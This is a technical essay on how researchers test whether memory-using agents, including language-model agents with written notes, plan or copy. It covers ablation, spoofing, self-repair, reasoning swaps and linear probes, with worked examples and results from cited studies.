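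Averaging works well for a list of rewards because it leaves the agent no reason to prefer either door. It works less well for transitions, because the average of two vectors for different routes may not represent any route. A researcher can also leave the store alone and average what the agent reads from it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes replacing a transformer's attention weights with equal weights for the current position and all earlier ones. With ten positions, each gets a weight of 0.1. The entries remain intact, but the affected parts of the network can no longer select them by content.

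Each piece of content stays realistic after shuffling, but the memory as a whole may not. In the building with the hall, shuffling the destinations could leave no route to room X. A random shuffle also leaves an average of one entry in its original place, whatever the memory's size, so a small memory may barely change.

Swapping in a whole memory from another building lets us predict a particular choice. If the new memory contains "left 3, right 8", an agent that uses it should go right, just as the agent in the T-maze followed the wrong wall. But an agent with a map would also follow a swapped memory, so this test can't distinguish planning from looking up values. Changing a single fact in a map, such as the reward in room X, is more revealing because it works like a revaluation test.

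### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

An agent may fail after losing a component because it needed the missing information, or because whatever replaced the component misled it. Li and Janson (2024) call these effects deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Spoofing can make a network treat its input as a different one, or put the network in a state that it never encountered in training and handles badly.

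They measured the difference in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For each component, they searched for the constant output that did the least harm. Like a zero or an average, this constant contains no information about the sentence, so any extra damage from zeroing or averaging must come from spoofing.

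For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 33.0 per cent as much as averaging, and 17.7 per cent as much as substituting the component's output from a random sentence. Most of the damage from each of the three standard methods was therefore spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) suggests that zeroing has this problem because a transformer's components write to a shared stream of activity, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can disturb later components that matter for the task.

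Combining real values can still produce an unfamiliar state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 5 centred on the origin. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (5, 5), which lies outside the circle, about 7.1 from its centre. Similarly, joining half of one memory vector to half of another may produce an entry that the agent would never write.

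Such a state can be harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect the rest of the network. It can also activate a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs, and that pathway may produce the answer the researcher expected. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them.

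A common safeguard is to check how far an edited state is from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at detecting successes that depended on a hidden pathway, while guessing would score 0.5. Interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to the natural states than the others were.

It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on one grammar task, but only when the method deliberately avoided the part of the activity known to carry the answer. The low figures may be underestimates, because Liu and Chen's detector often missed pathways in which every unit stayed within its normal range.

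For a memory agent, the safest replacement is usually a complete entry or a complete memory that the agent wrote in another episode. The replacement may still mislead the agent, but the researcher knows what false information it contains and can predict how the agent should choose in response.

### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also leave behaviour unchanged even if the agent was using that component. Suppose an agent has both a planner and stored values, and a researcher disables the planner before anything in the two rooms has changed. The stored values still favour left, so the agent goes left as before, even though the planner may have been making that choice until it was disabled.

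Researchers have studied this kind of compensation, called self-repair, mostly in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disrupted single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. Later layers changed their output in response. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score for the model's original answer. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so it hadn't learned to compensate by training with parts missing.

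Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They compared the change in the correct word's score with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete, sometimes overshot, and varied greatly from word to word. Possibly 30 per cent of it came from normalisation, a step that divides the network's activity by its overall size. Removing a head often reduces that size, so normalisation scales up everything that remains, which repairs the score without a backup component.

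Some repair does involve other heads. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 small has three heads that copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changed the model's original margin of 2.57 in favour of the correct name by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

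Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the rest of the model is intact. They therefore measure each component's effect with the main components present and with them removed, and look for an increase. This method found the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score was only 0.40 when they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the increase wasn't a general response to damage.

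Some of the compensating heads were already active before the removal. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the repair in this task to two heads that normally suppress the correct name. When the three copying heads are removed, these two have less to suppress, so they lower the correct name's score by less.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair generally works this way. Suppose one component adds 3 to an answer's score and a second always subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, for a net effect of 2. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. This looks like repair, but the second component is following the same rule as before.

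Researchers tested whether some model components act as backups by changing the strength of a signal in small steps while four language models judged statements true or false. A backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Instead, 68 of the 81 components they examined changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Straight lines fitted to the effects at three signal strengths predicted the effects at two others fairly well.

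The same experiment shows another problem with zeroing. Suppose a component's activity is 6 for a true statement and 2 for a false one, so the neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Changing the activity from 6 to 2 reverses the signal. Changing it from 6 to 0 reverses the signal and doubles its strength, though a researcher may think the signal is gone. Averages and random replacements have a similar problem, because the strength of the resulting signal differs from one input to the next.

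I think this explains much of the compensation, but I'm not yet convinced it explains all of it. The main experiments used one task and measured a single word of the answer. In GPT-2 small, three of the ten heads that the method could reach didn't follow the rule. Gong's measurements are useful either way, because they show which components become more important after a removal without assuming why.

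None of these models had an external memory, so the results don't show how much a memory agent would compensate for a removed component. Such an agent can also recover by acting. If a researcher erased an EPN's memory halfway through an episode, the agent could explore the neighbourhood again and still reach several goals. Its first few moves after the removal would be better evidence than its final score.

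### A double dissociation

Researchers who study brain damage have long dealt with similar problems by looking for a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs task B but not task A. An injury that made a patient worse at everything would impair both tasks.

The same design works for an agent with both a store of values and a planner that reads stored transitions. The design needs two tests at the junction, each repeated in many new buildings so that the agent can't rely on a map in its weights.

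In the lookup test, the agent tries both doors and stores what each one earned, but the researcher stops it from recording transitions, so the planner has none to use. The stored values give the right answer. In the planning test, the agent records both values and transitions. The researcher then swaps the routes, as in the earlier revaluation test, and blocks updates to the stored values, which now favour the wrong door.

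To remove the stored values, the researcher replaces them with the empty store that the agent has at the start of an episode. To remove the planner, the researcher replaces its output with the output it gave at the start of another episode, when it had no transitions to read. The agent has met both of these states many times in training. An agent that plans when it can and otherwise uses its stored values should then make the following percentages of correct first choices:

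| Removed | Lookup test | Planning test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Stored values | 50 | 100 |
| Planner | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Unrelated memory entries | 100 | 100 |

General damage from unfamiliar inputs should lower the scores on both tests, but here each removal affects only one. Compensation is easier to spot in the planning test because the stored values lead to the wrong door. If they take over when the planner is removed, the score falls to 0 instead of staying high. Removing the stored values as well should then raise the score to 50, which general damage would not easily explain.

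A real agent will produce less clear-cut results, and the removals are informative only if the intact agent does well on both tests. Its components may also depend on each other. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports the reverse of the removal described earlier, keeping the search but removing guidance from the network that proposes moves. Search then failed completely in two of the three environments, Lunar Lander and Breakout. In an agent like this, removing the learned responses would lower scores on both tests, even if the agent normally plans.

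Training the agent with randomly missing components would get it used to removals, but it might also train each component to do the other's job. The row with both components removed is a check on this. If the score there stays well above 50 per cent, the agent has kept the information somewhere else, perhaps in its working memory or, as in the T-maze, in its position.

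## Language-model agents with written memories

A language model can read both memories from the two-room example, the list of values and the map, because both can be written as text. Its notebook often also records what the agent did, such as "At the junction I turned left." An agent that retrieves this sentence may turn left again without needing a stored reward or any fact about where the left door leads.

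Language models tend to copy in this way because developers train them to continue text, and a solved task in the context strongly indicates how to continue when a similar task follows it. By the definitions used so far, copying is a form of model-free control, since the agent responds without consulting a model of its environment. But a test designed to detect cached values can miss it. If a researcher changes a recorded reward from 10 to 0, an agent that chooses by stored values will choose differently, while an agent that copies actions will still repeat the recorded action.

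Lengyel and Dayan's episodic controller also repeats remembered actions, but it selects them by the reward they earned. A language-model agent may instead store all its attempts, including failures, and retrieve the one that looks most like the current task.

An agent can instead reason from retrieved facts to an action that no entry recommends. If its notebook contains only "left leads to X" and "X holds 10", it has no recommended action to copy. Longer routes are harder to interpret. In the building with the hall, the best route is new, but each of its two steps appears in an earlier episode, so an agent could assemble the route by copying them.

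### How closely agents follow retrieved examples

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how much agents' outputs resemble the examples they retrieve. They used three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. Each agent stored past tasks with its outputs and retrieved those most similar to the next task as examples. In the table, an embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text.

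| Agent | Task | Examples retrieved | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Write code to answer questions about hospital records | 4 | Angle between text embeddings | Code-plagiarism score |
| AgentDriver | Predict a car's path | 1 | Distance between vectors for the car's state, goal and recent path | Distance between paths |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identify the type of attack in network traffic | 3 | Average relative difference between traffic features | Similarity of text embeddings |

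For AgentDriver, they converted the distance between two paths into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²)

Identical paths score 1. A squared distance of 0.1 gives about 0.90, and a squared distance of 2 gives about 0.14.

In all three agents, the more similar a retrieved input was to the current task, the more similar the agent's output was to the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. They found the same pattern when they ran AgentDriver with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

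The correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks usually have similar answers. A good driver with no memory would steer similarly in two nearly identical situations. Xiong and colleagues also plotted running averages over all the tasks so far, and two averages that both rise as the memory fills will correlate even if the two measures are unrelated on individual tasks. For AgentDriver, the appendix also defines output similarity by comparing the predicted path with the correct one, which, taken literally, measures accuracy.

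A second experiment gives better evidence. For each task, Xiong and colleagues let AgentDriver retrieve the same examples as before but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the correct paths. Performance differed immediately, so the stored outputs were influencing what the agent did. In another run, they added random noise to the outputs in AgentDriver's initial memory, and the agent's performance dropped within 500 tasks even though it stored nothing new.

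Errors spread when an agent also stores what it produces. It retrieves a bad path, imitates it, and saves the imitation, which leaves two bad examples it can retrieve in later tasks. How far errors spread depends on what the agent is allowed to store. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| New outputs stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
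| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those close to the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything made two of the agents worse than storing nothing, but it hardly affected the CIC-IoT Agent. In AgentDriver, the performance gap between using the agent's own examples and using corrected ones widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's approval. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own examples than with the corrected ones.

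The strict filter makes copying harder to distinguish from acting on stored values. The agent saves a new example only if it succeeded, so reward determines which new examples it saves, even if none of its examples includes a reward. The agent could then copy them without considering reward, and its behavior would still look much like that of an episodic controller.

One deletion rule that Xiong and colleagues tested uses stored values more explicitly. For each stored example, the system keeps an average score for the tasks on which it has used that example. It deletes examples that still have a low average after several retrievals. The average is in effect a cached value for an example instead of an action. With accurate scores, the rule raised EHRAgent's success from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent and the CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent. With a language model's scores, it lowered the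 CIC-IoT Agent's success from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent. A researcher who studied only the language model's choices would overlook these values, because the memory-management software stores them.

### Errors that return after deletion

Many agents also write general rules and summaries based on their experience. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe error reproduction, in which a mistake in such a rule survives the rule's deletion. Suppose an agent has written "turn right at the junction". It goes right, earns 4 in room Y, and stores a record of the trip. A researcher then deletes the rule. When the agent next reviews its records, it finds a trip to the right that ended in a reward, and writes "turning right works".

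If an agent behaves the same after researchers ablate a note from its written memory, it may have ignored the note, or it may still have other entries that came from following it. Researchers can tell these apart by restoring a copy of the agent from before it wrote the note, or by also removing every record it made while the note was in its context. The second method requires the system to log which notes were in the context at each step.

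Wang and colleagues kept a log of this kind and looked for signs that harmful notes lead to more harmful notes. They flagged a note if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, notes based on records made while a flagged note was present were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. They say this doesn't establish a cause. Difficult tasks may repeatedly retrieve the same notes, which would make both those notes and the notes derived from them look harmful. They don't report how many notes were in each group.

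A smaller experiment changed the notes directly. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of instructions for the same purpose, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. It succeeded on 23 per cent without instructions, 40 per cent with the correct ones and 20 per cent with the incorrect ones. The contents of the instructions clearly mattered, since results with the correct and incorrect versions differed by 20 points, or six tasks. The evidence that incorrect instructions are worse than none is much weaker, because those results differed by about one task.

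To limit repeated errors, Wang and colleagues built an agent that keeps raw records, writes new guidance for each task, and then discards that guidance. They compared it with a version that saved its guidance for later tasks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
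| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

In all four settings, the agent did better when it worked out what to do from raw records than when it reused old conclusions. Errors can still return through the records, because the agent was acting on its temporary guidance when it made those records.

This agent also combines several of the mechanisms described earlier. Before each task, it decides whether to use its records directly, extract a pattern of actions from past successes, write a plan with subgoals, or write warnings based on past failures. It chooses by averaging the rewards each method earned on similar tasks, giving more weight to closer and more recent ones, and adding a bonus for methods it has rarely tried. NEC estimates the value of an action in much the same way. The agent may therefore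 write a plan because planning has a high stored value.

### No memory, intact memory and altered memory

The most direct way to measure what an entry does is to ask the same question with and without it. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, added a third condition with an altered version of the entry. The model answers once with no memory, once with a single intact memory, and once with the altered memory. Two differences summarise the scores:

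Utility = score with memory − score without memory

Stability = score with memory − score with altered memory

Srivastava tested this on 87 questions about long conversations. Each question had its own set of memories, some useful, some irrelevant and some deliberately misleading.

| Type of memory | Average utility | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +0.307 | +0.027 |
| Irrelevant | −0.009 | 0.000 |
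| Harmful | −0.033 | +0.001 |

Useful memories improved the answers considerably. Harmful memories seem almost harmless here, but only 3.4 per cent of the model's answers without any memory counted as successes, so harmful memories could hardly make them worse.

The altered useful memories still raised the score by 0.307 − 0.027 = 0.280, or about 91 per cent of the original gain. What this means depends on the alteration, because an agent that uses the fact in a memory should do about equally well if only the wording changed, but much worse if the fact changed. A test for planning needs both kinds of alteration. For example, "X holds 10" could become "there is a reward of 10 in X" in one condition and "X holds 0" in the other. If the agent is planning, only the new reward should change its choice.

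Srivastava's system accepts a memory if its utility is positive and its stability is zero or more. The rule is meant to exclude memories that help only because of brittle wording, but its stability condition excludes only memories that score higher when altered. For example, if an agent scores 0.4 without a memory, 0.9 with it and 0.4 with the altered version, the alteration has removed the memory's whole benefit. The system still accepts the memory, because utility and stability are both +0.5.

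The system rejected all the harmful memories, but it had labels identifying them, as Srivastava acknowledges. It also needs the correct answer to calculate the scores. Neither is a problem for researchers diagnosing an agent, because they usually wrote the memories and know the best action. A bigger limitation is that the system tests candidates one at a time, so it can miss facts that are useful only in combination.

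### Why logs don't reveal what a memory does

Ordinary logs may not be able to replace these extra runs. Researchers could compare the agent's success when it retrieved a memory with its success when it didn't, but whatever causes the agent to retrieve the memory may also make the task harder. If an agent looks up "the left corridor is blocked" only in difficult buildings, its success rate in the logs will be low when it reads this note, even if the note helps.

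A memory that the agent never retrieves creates a different problem, which Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, analyse formally. For a given question, they split a memory's effect into two parts:

effect of storing it = probability of retrieving it × effect once retrieved

Suppose an agent retrieves a note a quarter of the time, and the note raises its chance of success by 0.4 when retrieved. Storing the note then raises the overall chance of success by 0.1. If the agent never retrieves the note, storing it has no effect, even if the note would have been useful. A researcher who repeatedly adds and deletes the note will then estimate its effect at zero, and could mistake this for evidence that the note is worthless.

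In Behnam and Wang's experiments on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, the agent never retrieved 61 of the 113 memories it needed (54 per cent). On LoCoMo, a similar benchmark, it never retrieved 67 per cent. When they added or removed memories at random on LongMemEval, the retrieved text stayed the same 52 per cent of the time.

They randomise part of what the agent retrieves. In their main setup, the context has room for six memories. The usual search fills most of these places, and a random draw from a chosen pool fills the rest. For example, 90 trials with two random places each give 180 draws. With 32 memories in the pool, the draws are balanced so that each memory appears in a random place five or six times. The estimated effect of a memory is the average score on the trials with that memory minus the average on the others. Since chance decides which trials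 get the memory, the difficulty of a trial can't influence the draw.

Behnam and Wang used AUC to measure how well the estimates separated needed memories from unneeded ones. AUC is the probability that a needed memory receives a higher estimate than an unneeded one, so guessing would score 0.5. Randomising the store scored 0.54 and randomising retrieval scored 0.66. The two methods were practically equal for memories that the agent already retrieved at least 80 per cent of the time, so the improvement came from memories it would otherwise rarely or never have read.

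The pool has to contain the right memories, and Behnam and Wang made sure that it did. When they tried three practical rules for choosing a pool without knowing which memories were needed, the rules found almost none of them. This is a serious limitation for a deployed agent, but it matters less in a diagnostic experiment in which the researcher knows which entries are relevant.

One of their other results is particularly relevant to planning. The agent answered about 20 per cent of questions correctly until it had retrieved every memory it needed, and then its success jumped to 73 per cent. A planner at the junction should show the same pattern. Suppose it knows nothing else about the building, and its context may contain "left leads to X", "X holds 10", both or neither:

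| In the context | Chance of going left |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 50% |
| "Left leads to X" | 50% |
| "X holds 10" | 50% |
| Both facts | 100% |

Neither fact alone changes the choice, because the agent needs both to connect the reward to a door. If the reward fact is present on a fifth of the trials, the door fact raises the chance of going left by 50 percentage points on those trials and has no effect on the rest, so its average effect will appear to be only 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. An agent that copies would go left after reading the single sentence "I turned left". Researchers who want to detect planning should therefore randomise pairs of facts and look for an effect that appears only when both are present.

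### Changing the situation so that a memory no longer applies

Researchers can also keep the memory fixed and change the agent's situation so that the memory no longer fits. An agent that copies the memory will still act on it, while an agent that reasons about its situation should adapt the memory or ignore it.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarness*, trained a small language model to explicitly adapt stored advice to its current situation. Each memory contains a piece of advice and the agent's observation from when it learned that advice. Before acting, the agent compares that observation with its present one and either rewrites the advice for the new situation or rejects the memory. The main stage of training included no examples of good rewriting and rewarded the agent almost entirely for completing tasks.

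To check whether the agent made this comparison, they replaced the old observation with one from a random memory. The agent then rejected 13.3 per cent of memories instead of 8.7 per cent in ALFWorld, and 63.3 per cent instead of 56.0 per cent in WebShop. They also built 1,000 cases by having another language model make the smallest edit to the current situation that would stop the retrieved memory from applying. The table shows what the agent did with the advice.

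| Environment | Situation | Left unchanged | Adapted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Original | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| ALFWorld | Edited | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
| WebShop | Original | 0.0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| WebShop | Edited | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The agent responded only weakly to the edits. In ALFWorld, it still passed on 37.3 per cent of the memories unchanged when they should no longer have applied. Some of the edits may have failed to make the memory inapplicable, which would make the agent look less sensitive than it is. In WebShop, it rejected most memories even in the original situation, which limited how much effect the edits could have.

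Wu and colleagues scored only the agent's written advice in these cases and didn't let it act, so the scores don't show how it would have used the advice. This agent doesn't depend much on its memory. In ALFWorld it completed 85.2 per cent of tasks with the full system, 83.0 per cent with its memory switched off, and 79.6 per cent when it received old memories without rewriting them. It could therefore adapt its advice sensibly while most of its actions came from skills stored in its weights. Adapting advice also isn't necessarily planning, since the agent may have learned which changes of situation call for which changes of wording.

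### When a second model provides the reminders

In some systems, one model manages the memory and another acts. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs an acting agent with a memory agent that watches the acting agent's recent steps and keeps notes. Some notes record facts, such as requirements and file paths, and others record attempts and their results. At regular intervals, the memory agent updates the notes and decides whether to send the acting agent a short reminder.

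Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 37.6 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, on its own and 45.9 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. On τ²-Bench, which tests agents that talk to customers and use tools, its success rate rose from 55.0 to 61.8 per cent.

These gains alone don't show that the memory helped. Opus 4.6 is the stronger model, and it could have helped just by reading the recent steps and giving good advice. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting agent, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points. The natural control is to run the second model without its bank of notes, so that it gives advice without a maintained memory. The researchers report that selective reminders did better than guidance from an advisor alone, and also better than showing the acting agent the whole bank or sending it a reminder every time. The last two comparisons suggest that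 the timing of a note matters as well as its content.

A reminder can also move the planning from the acting agent to the memory agent. If the memory agent combines "left leads to X" with "X holds 10" and sends "go left", it has planned and the acting agent has only followed an instruction. Testing the acting agent alone would suggest that the system copies, while testing the whole system would suggest that it plans. Researchers should save the reminders and check whether they contain facts, conclusions or both.

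### Exchanging the written reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can therefore test an intermediate step between what the agent retrieves and what it does.

Suppose two copies of an agent stand at the junction. The first copy's notes contain "X holds 10" and "Y holds 4", and it writes reasoning that favours going left. In the second copy's notes the two rewards are swapped, so its reasoning favours going right. A researcher leaves the first copy's notes and history unchanged, replaces its reasoning with the second copy's, and lets it choose. If it now goes right, the written reasoning affects its action. If it still goes left, its notes can determine the action without going through the written reasoning.

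The exchange may disturb the agent just because the text came from elsewhere. As a control, a researcher can exchange reasoning between two runs that had the same notes and reached the same conclusion. If the agent changes its action in 5 of 100 control exchanges and in 80 of 100 exchanges with the opposite conclusion, the disturbance alone can't explain the difference. If the agent still goes left despite the exchanged reasoning, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have detected that the reasoning contradicts its notes and followed the notes, even though it normally relies on its reasoning.

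This test covers only the step from reasoning to action. To test the step from memory to reasoning, the researcher has to change a note and let the agent write new reasoning. If the new reasoning fits the changed note, and swapping the reasoning changes the action, that is good evidence that the memory can affect the action through the written reasoning.

Exchanging the reasoning text does not show how the model gets from that text to an action. The text probably ends with a phrase such as "so I should go right", and the agent may copy this conclusion without using the argument before it. Removing the conclusion would show whether the agent can complete the argument itself. A researcher could also change a reward in the argument but keep the old conclusion. If the agent still follows that conclusion, it is copying from its own reasoning, as it might copy from a note.

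The model may also have chosen a door before writing anything and then produced an argument to fit. The written reasoning would then state a decision the model had reached by some other process, perhaps a lookup. Swapping the text can't detect this, because the agent might follow the new text in either case. Finding out what the model had computed before it began to write would require examining its internal activity, for example with probes for values.

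### Crossing a changed fact with an unchanged action

Copying and planning give different results if a fact changes but the record of an old action does not. A two-factor design can distinguish copying from planning using only the agent's choices.

The agent's notes always contain "left leads to X", "right leads to Y" and "Y holds 4". The first factor is the reward in room X, which is either 10, as before, or 0. The second is whether the notes also contain the old record "At the junction I turned left." If they don't, they contain a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "At the junction I saw two doors." This gives four conditions, and each account of the agent predicts how often it will go left:

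| Account of the agent | X holds 10, no record | X holds 10, record | X holds 0, no record | X holds 0, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the record, or guesses without one | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Plans from the facts | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Has a habit of going left | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies the record, or plans without one | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A planner compares 10 with 4 when the fact is unchanged and 0 with 4 when it has changed, so the record doesn't affect its choice. An agent that copies the record follows it regardless of the reward in X. An agent with a habit stored in its weights ignores both the record and the reward.

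The agent in the last row is the most important to detect. It can plan, and it would pass an ordinary revaluation test in which the notes contain only facts. It fails only when the fact has changed and the notes also contain an old action to copy, which is common for an agent that keeps records of its work.

Real agents will probably give mixed results. Suppose an agent acts from habit on a proportion *h* of trials, copies on a proportion *c* when it has a record, and otherwise plans. When X holds 0, the predictions are:

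Without the record: P(left) = h

With the record: P(left) = h + c

If the agent goes left on 10 per cent of trials without the record and 40 per cent with it, then *h* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.3, which leaves 60 per cent for planning when the record is present. As with the weight in the two-step task, these proportions are valid only if the assumption behind them holds. An agent that always plans but gives the old record a little weight in every decision could produce the same figures.

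The design also needs some precautions:

- The entries should have dates, so that the agent knows "X holds 0" is newer than the record. Otherwise a planner might reasonably take the old trip as a sign that X is still worth visiting.
- The better door should be on the left in half the buildings and on the right in the other half.
- In some trials, the reward in X should fall only to 8, to catch an agent that switches whenever it reads about a change.
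- Researchers should confirm that the agent retrieved all the facts on every trial they count.

The record in this design contains no reward, so the design can't show whether an agent uses stored values. To test that, a researcher can remove the facts about the rooms and give the agent one of two records, "I turned left and earned 10" or "I turned left and earned 0". An agent that copies the recorded action goes left after reading either record, while an agent that uses stored values goes left after the first and tries the other door after the second.

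## Decoding values, maps and plans

Researchers can inspect an agent's memory and watch its choices, but the computation that connects the two happens in its activations. They can search those activations for values, maps and plans by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe gives each number in the hidden state *h* a weight and adds up the results:

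ŷ = w · h + b

The probe's estimate is ŷ = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the input vector, *w* is the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. If *h* is (2, 0.5, −1), *w* is (1, 4, −2) and *b* is 1, the estimate is 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7. To predict a category, such as the direction of the next move, the probe has one set of weights per category and picks the category with the highest score.

To train a probe for the distance to a goal, a researcher runs the agent, records its hidden state and the true distance at every step, and adjusts the probe's weights until its estimates are close to the true distances. The agent's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new episodes. No episode should be divided between the training and test data, because neighbouring steps have nearly identical hidden states, and a probe that had memorised step 50 would also do well on step 51.

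The probe should be simple because, if the hidden state contains a map, a large enough probe could learn to find shortest paths in it. The researcher would then decode distances that the agent had never worked out.

Even a linear probe can score well on a quantity the agent hasn't learned to compute. One control is to train the same kind of probe on the agent's raw inputs. If that probe does equally well, the quantity was already decodable without any computation by the agent. Another control is to probe an untrained copy of the network with random weights. A random network usually preserves much of the information in its input, so only the gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores reflects what the agent learned.

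A researcher can also shuffle the labels, so that each hidden state is paired with the distance from some other step, and train the probe again. The retrained probe should do no better than guessing on test episodes. If its score is still high, the scoring method is probably at fault, for instance because one answer is correct most of the time. The last control is to test the probe in environments that were not in its training data.

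### Three quantities from one code

Four squares, A to D, form a corridor with a goal to the right of D. Entering the goal earns a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the agent's hidden state has one unit per square, which is 1 when the agent is on that square and 0 otherwise.

| Square | Hidden state | Steps to goal | Value | Square to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 7.29 | B |
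| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 8.1 | C |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 9 | D |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 10 | Goal |

The agent's hidden state contains only its position. A distance probe with the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 is still always right, as is a value probe with the weights 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, and another probe can learn which square lies to the right. These results don't show that the agent has distances, values or a map, because the researcher supplied that information in the labels and the probes stored it in their weights. A probe could learn a random number for each square just as easily.

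After the goal moves to the left of A, the distance probe still gives 1 at square D, although the goal is now four steps away.

Some codes pass this test and are still ambiguous. Suppose a unit holds the correct number of steps to the goal in any corridor, and each step subtracts 1 from the reward instead of discounting it. If the goal is worth 10, the value is 10 minus the number of steps, so a linear probe can read it from the distance unit with a weight of −1 and a constant of 10. To separate value from distance, the researcher has to vary the reward. Three steps from the goal, the value is 7 if the goal is worth 10 and 2 if it is worth 5, but the distance unit is the same in both cases.

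A map determines the distance from every square, and much of the map can be inferred from those distances, since neighbouring squares usually differ by one step unless a wall separates them. This ambiguity between maps and distances affects the distance decoder in Episodic Planning Networks, as well as attempts to decode values from a transformer that learns mazes from context.

### A three-part test of planning

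Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban agent with a recurrent internal state and no separate memory store, so their study can't show how an agent plans from external memory. Their test is relevant here because it checks each of their requirements separately: that the agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them.

The board is 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The agent has three recurrent layers, which run three rounds of computation before each move, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square. This layout let the researchers probe each square separately. They probed for two concepts: the direction in which the agent will next move onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), and the correct one depends on what the agent later does.

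They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more, from a separate set of levels. They measured performance with the macro F1 score, which scores the probe on each of the five answers and averages the scores equally. They chose it over plain accuracy because "never" is the right answer for most squares. If 90 squares in 100 are "never", a probe that always gives that answer is 90 per cent accurate. That probe's F1 score would be about 0.95 for "never" and 0 for the other four answers, for an average of 0.19.

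Probes that read the agent's state did far better than probes that read the raw board. Adding the surrounding squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but made little difference to the state probes, which suggests that the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

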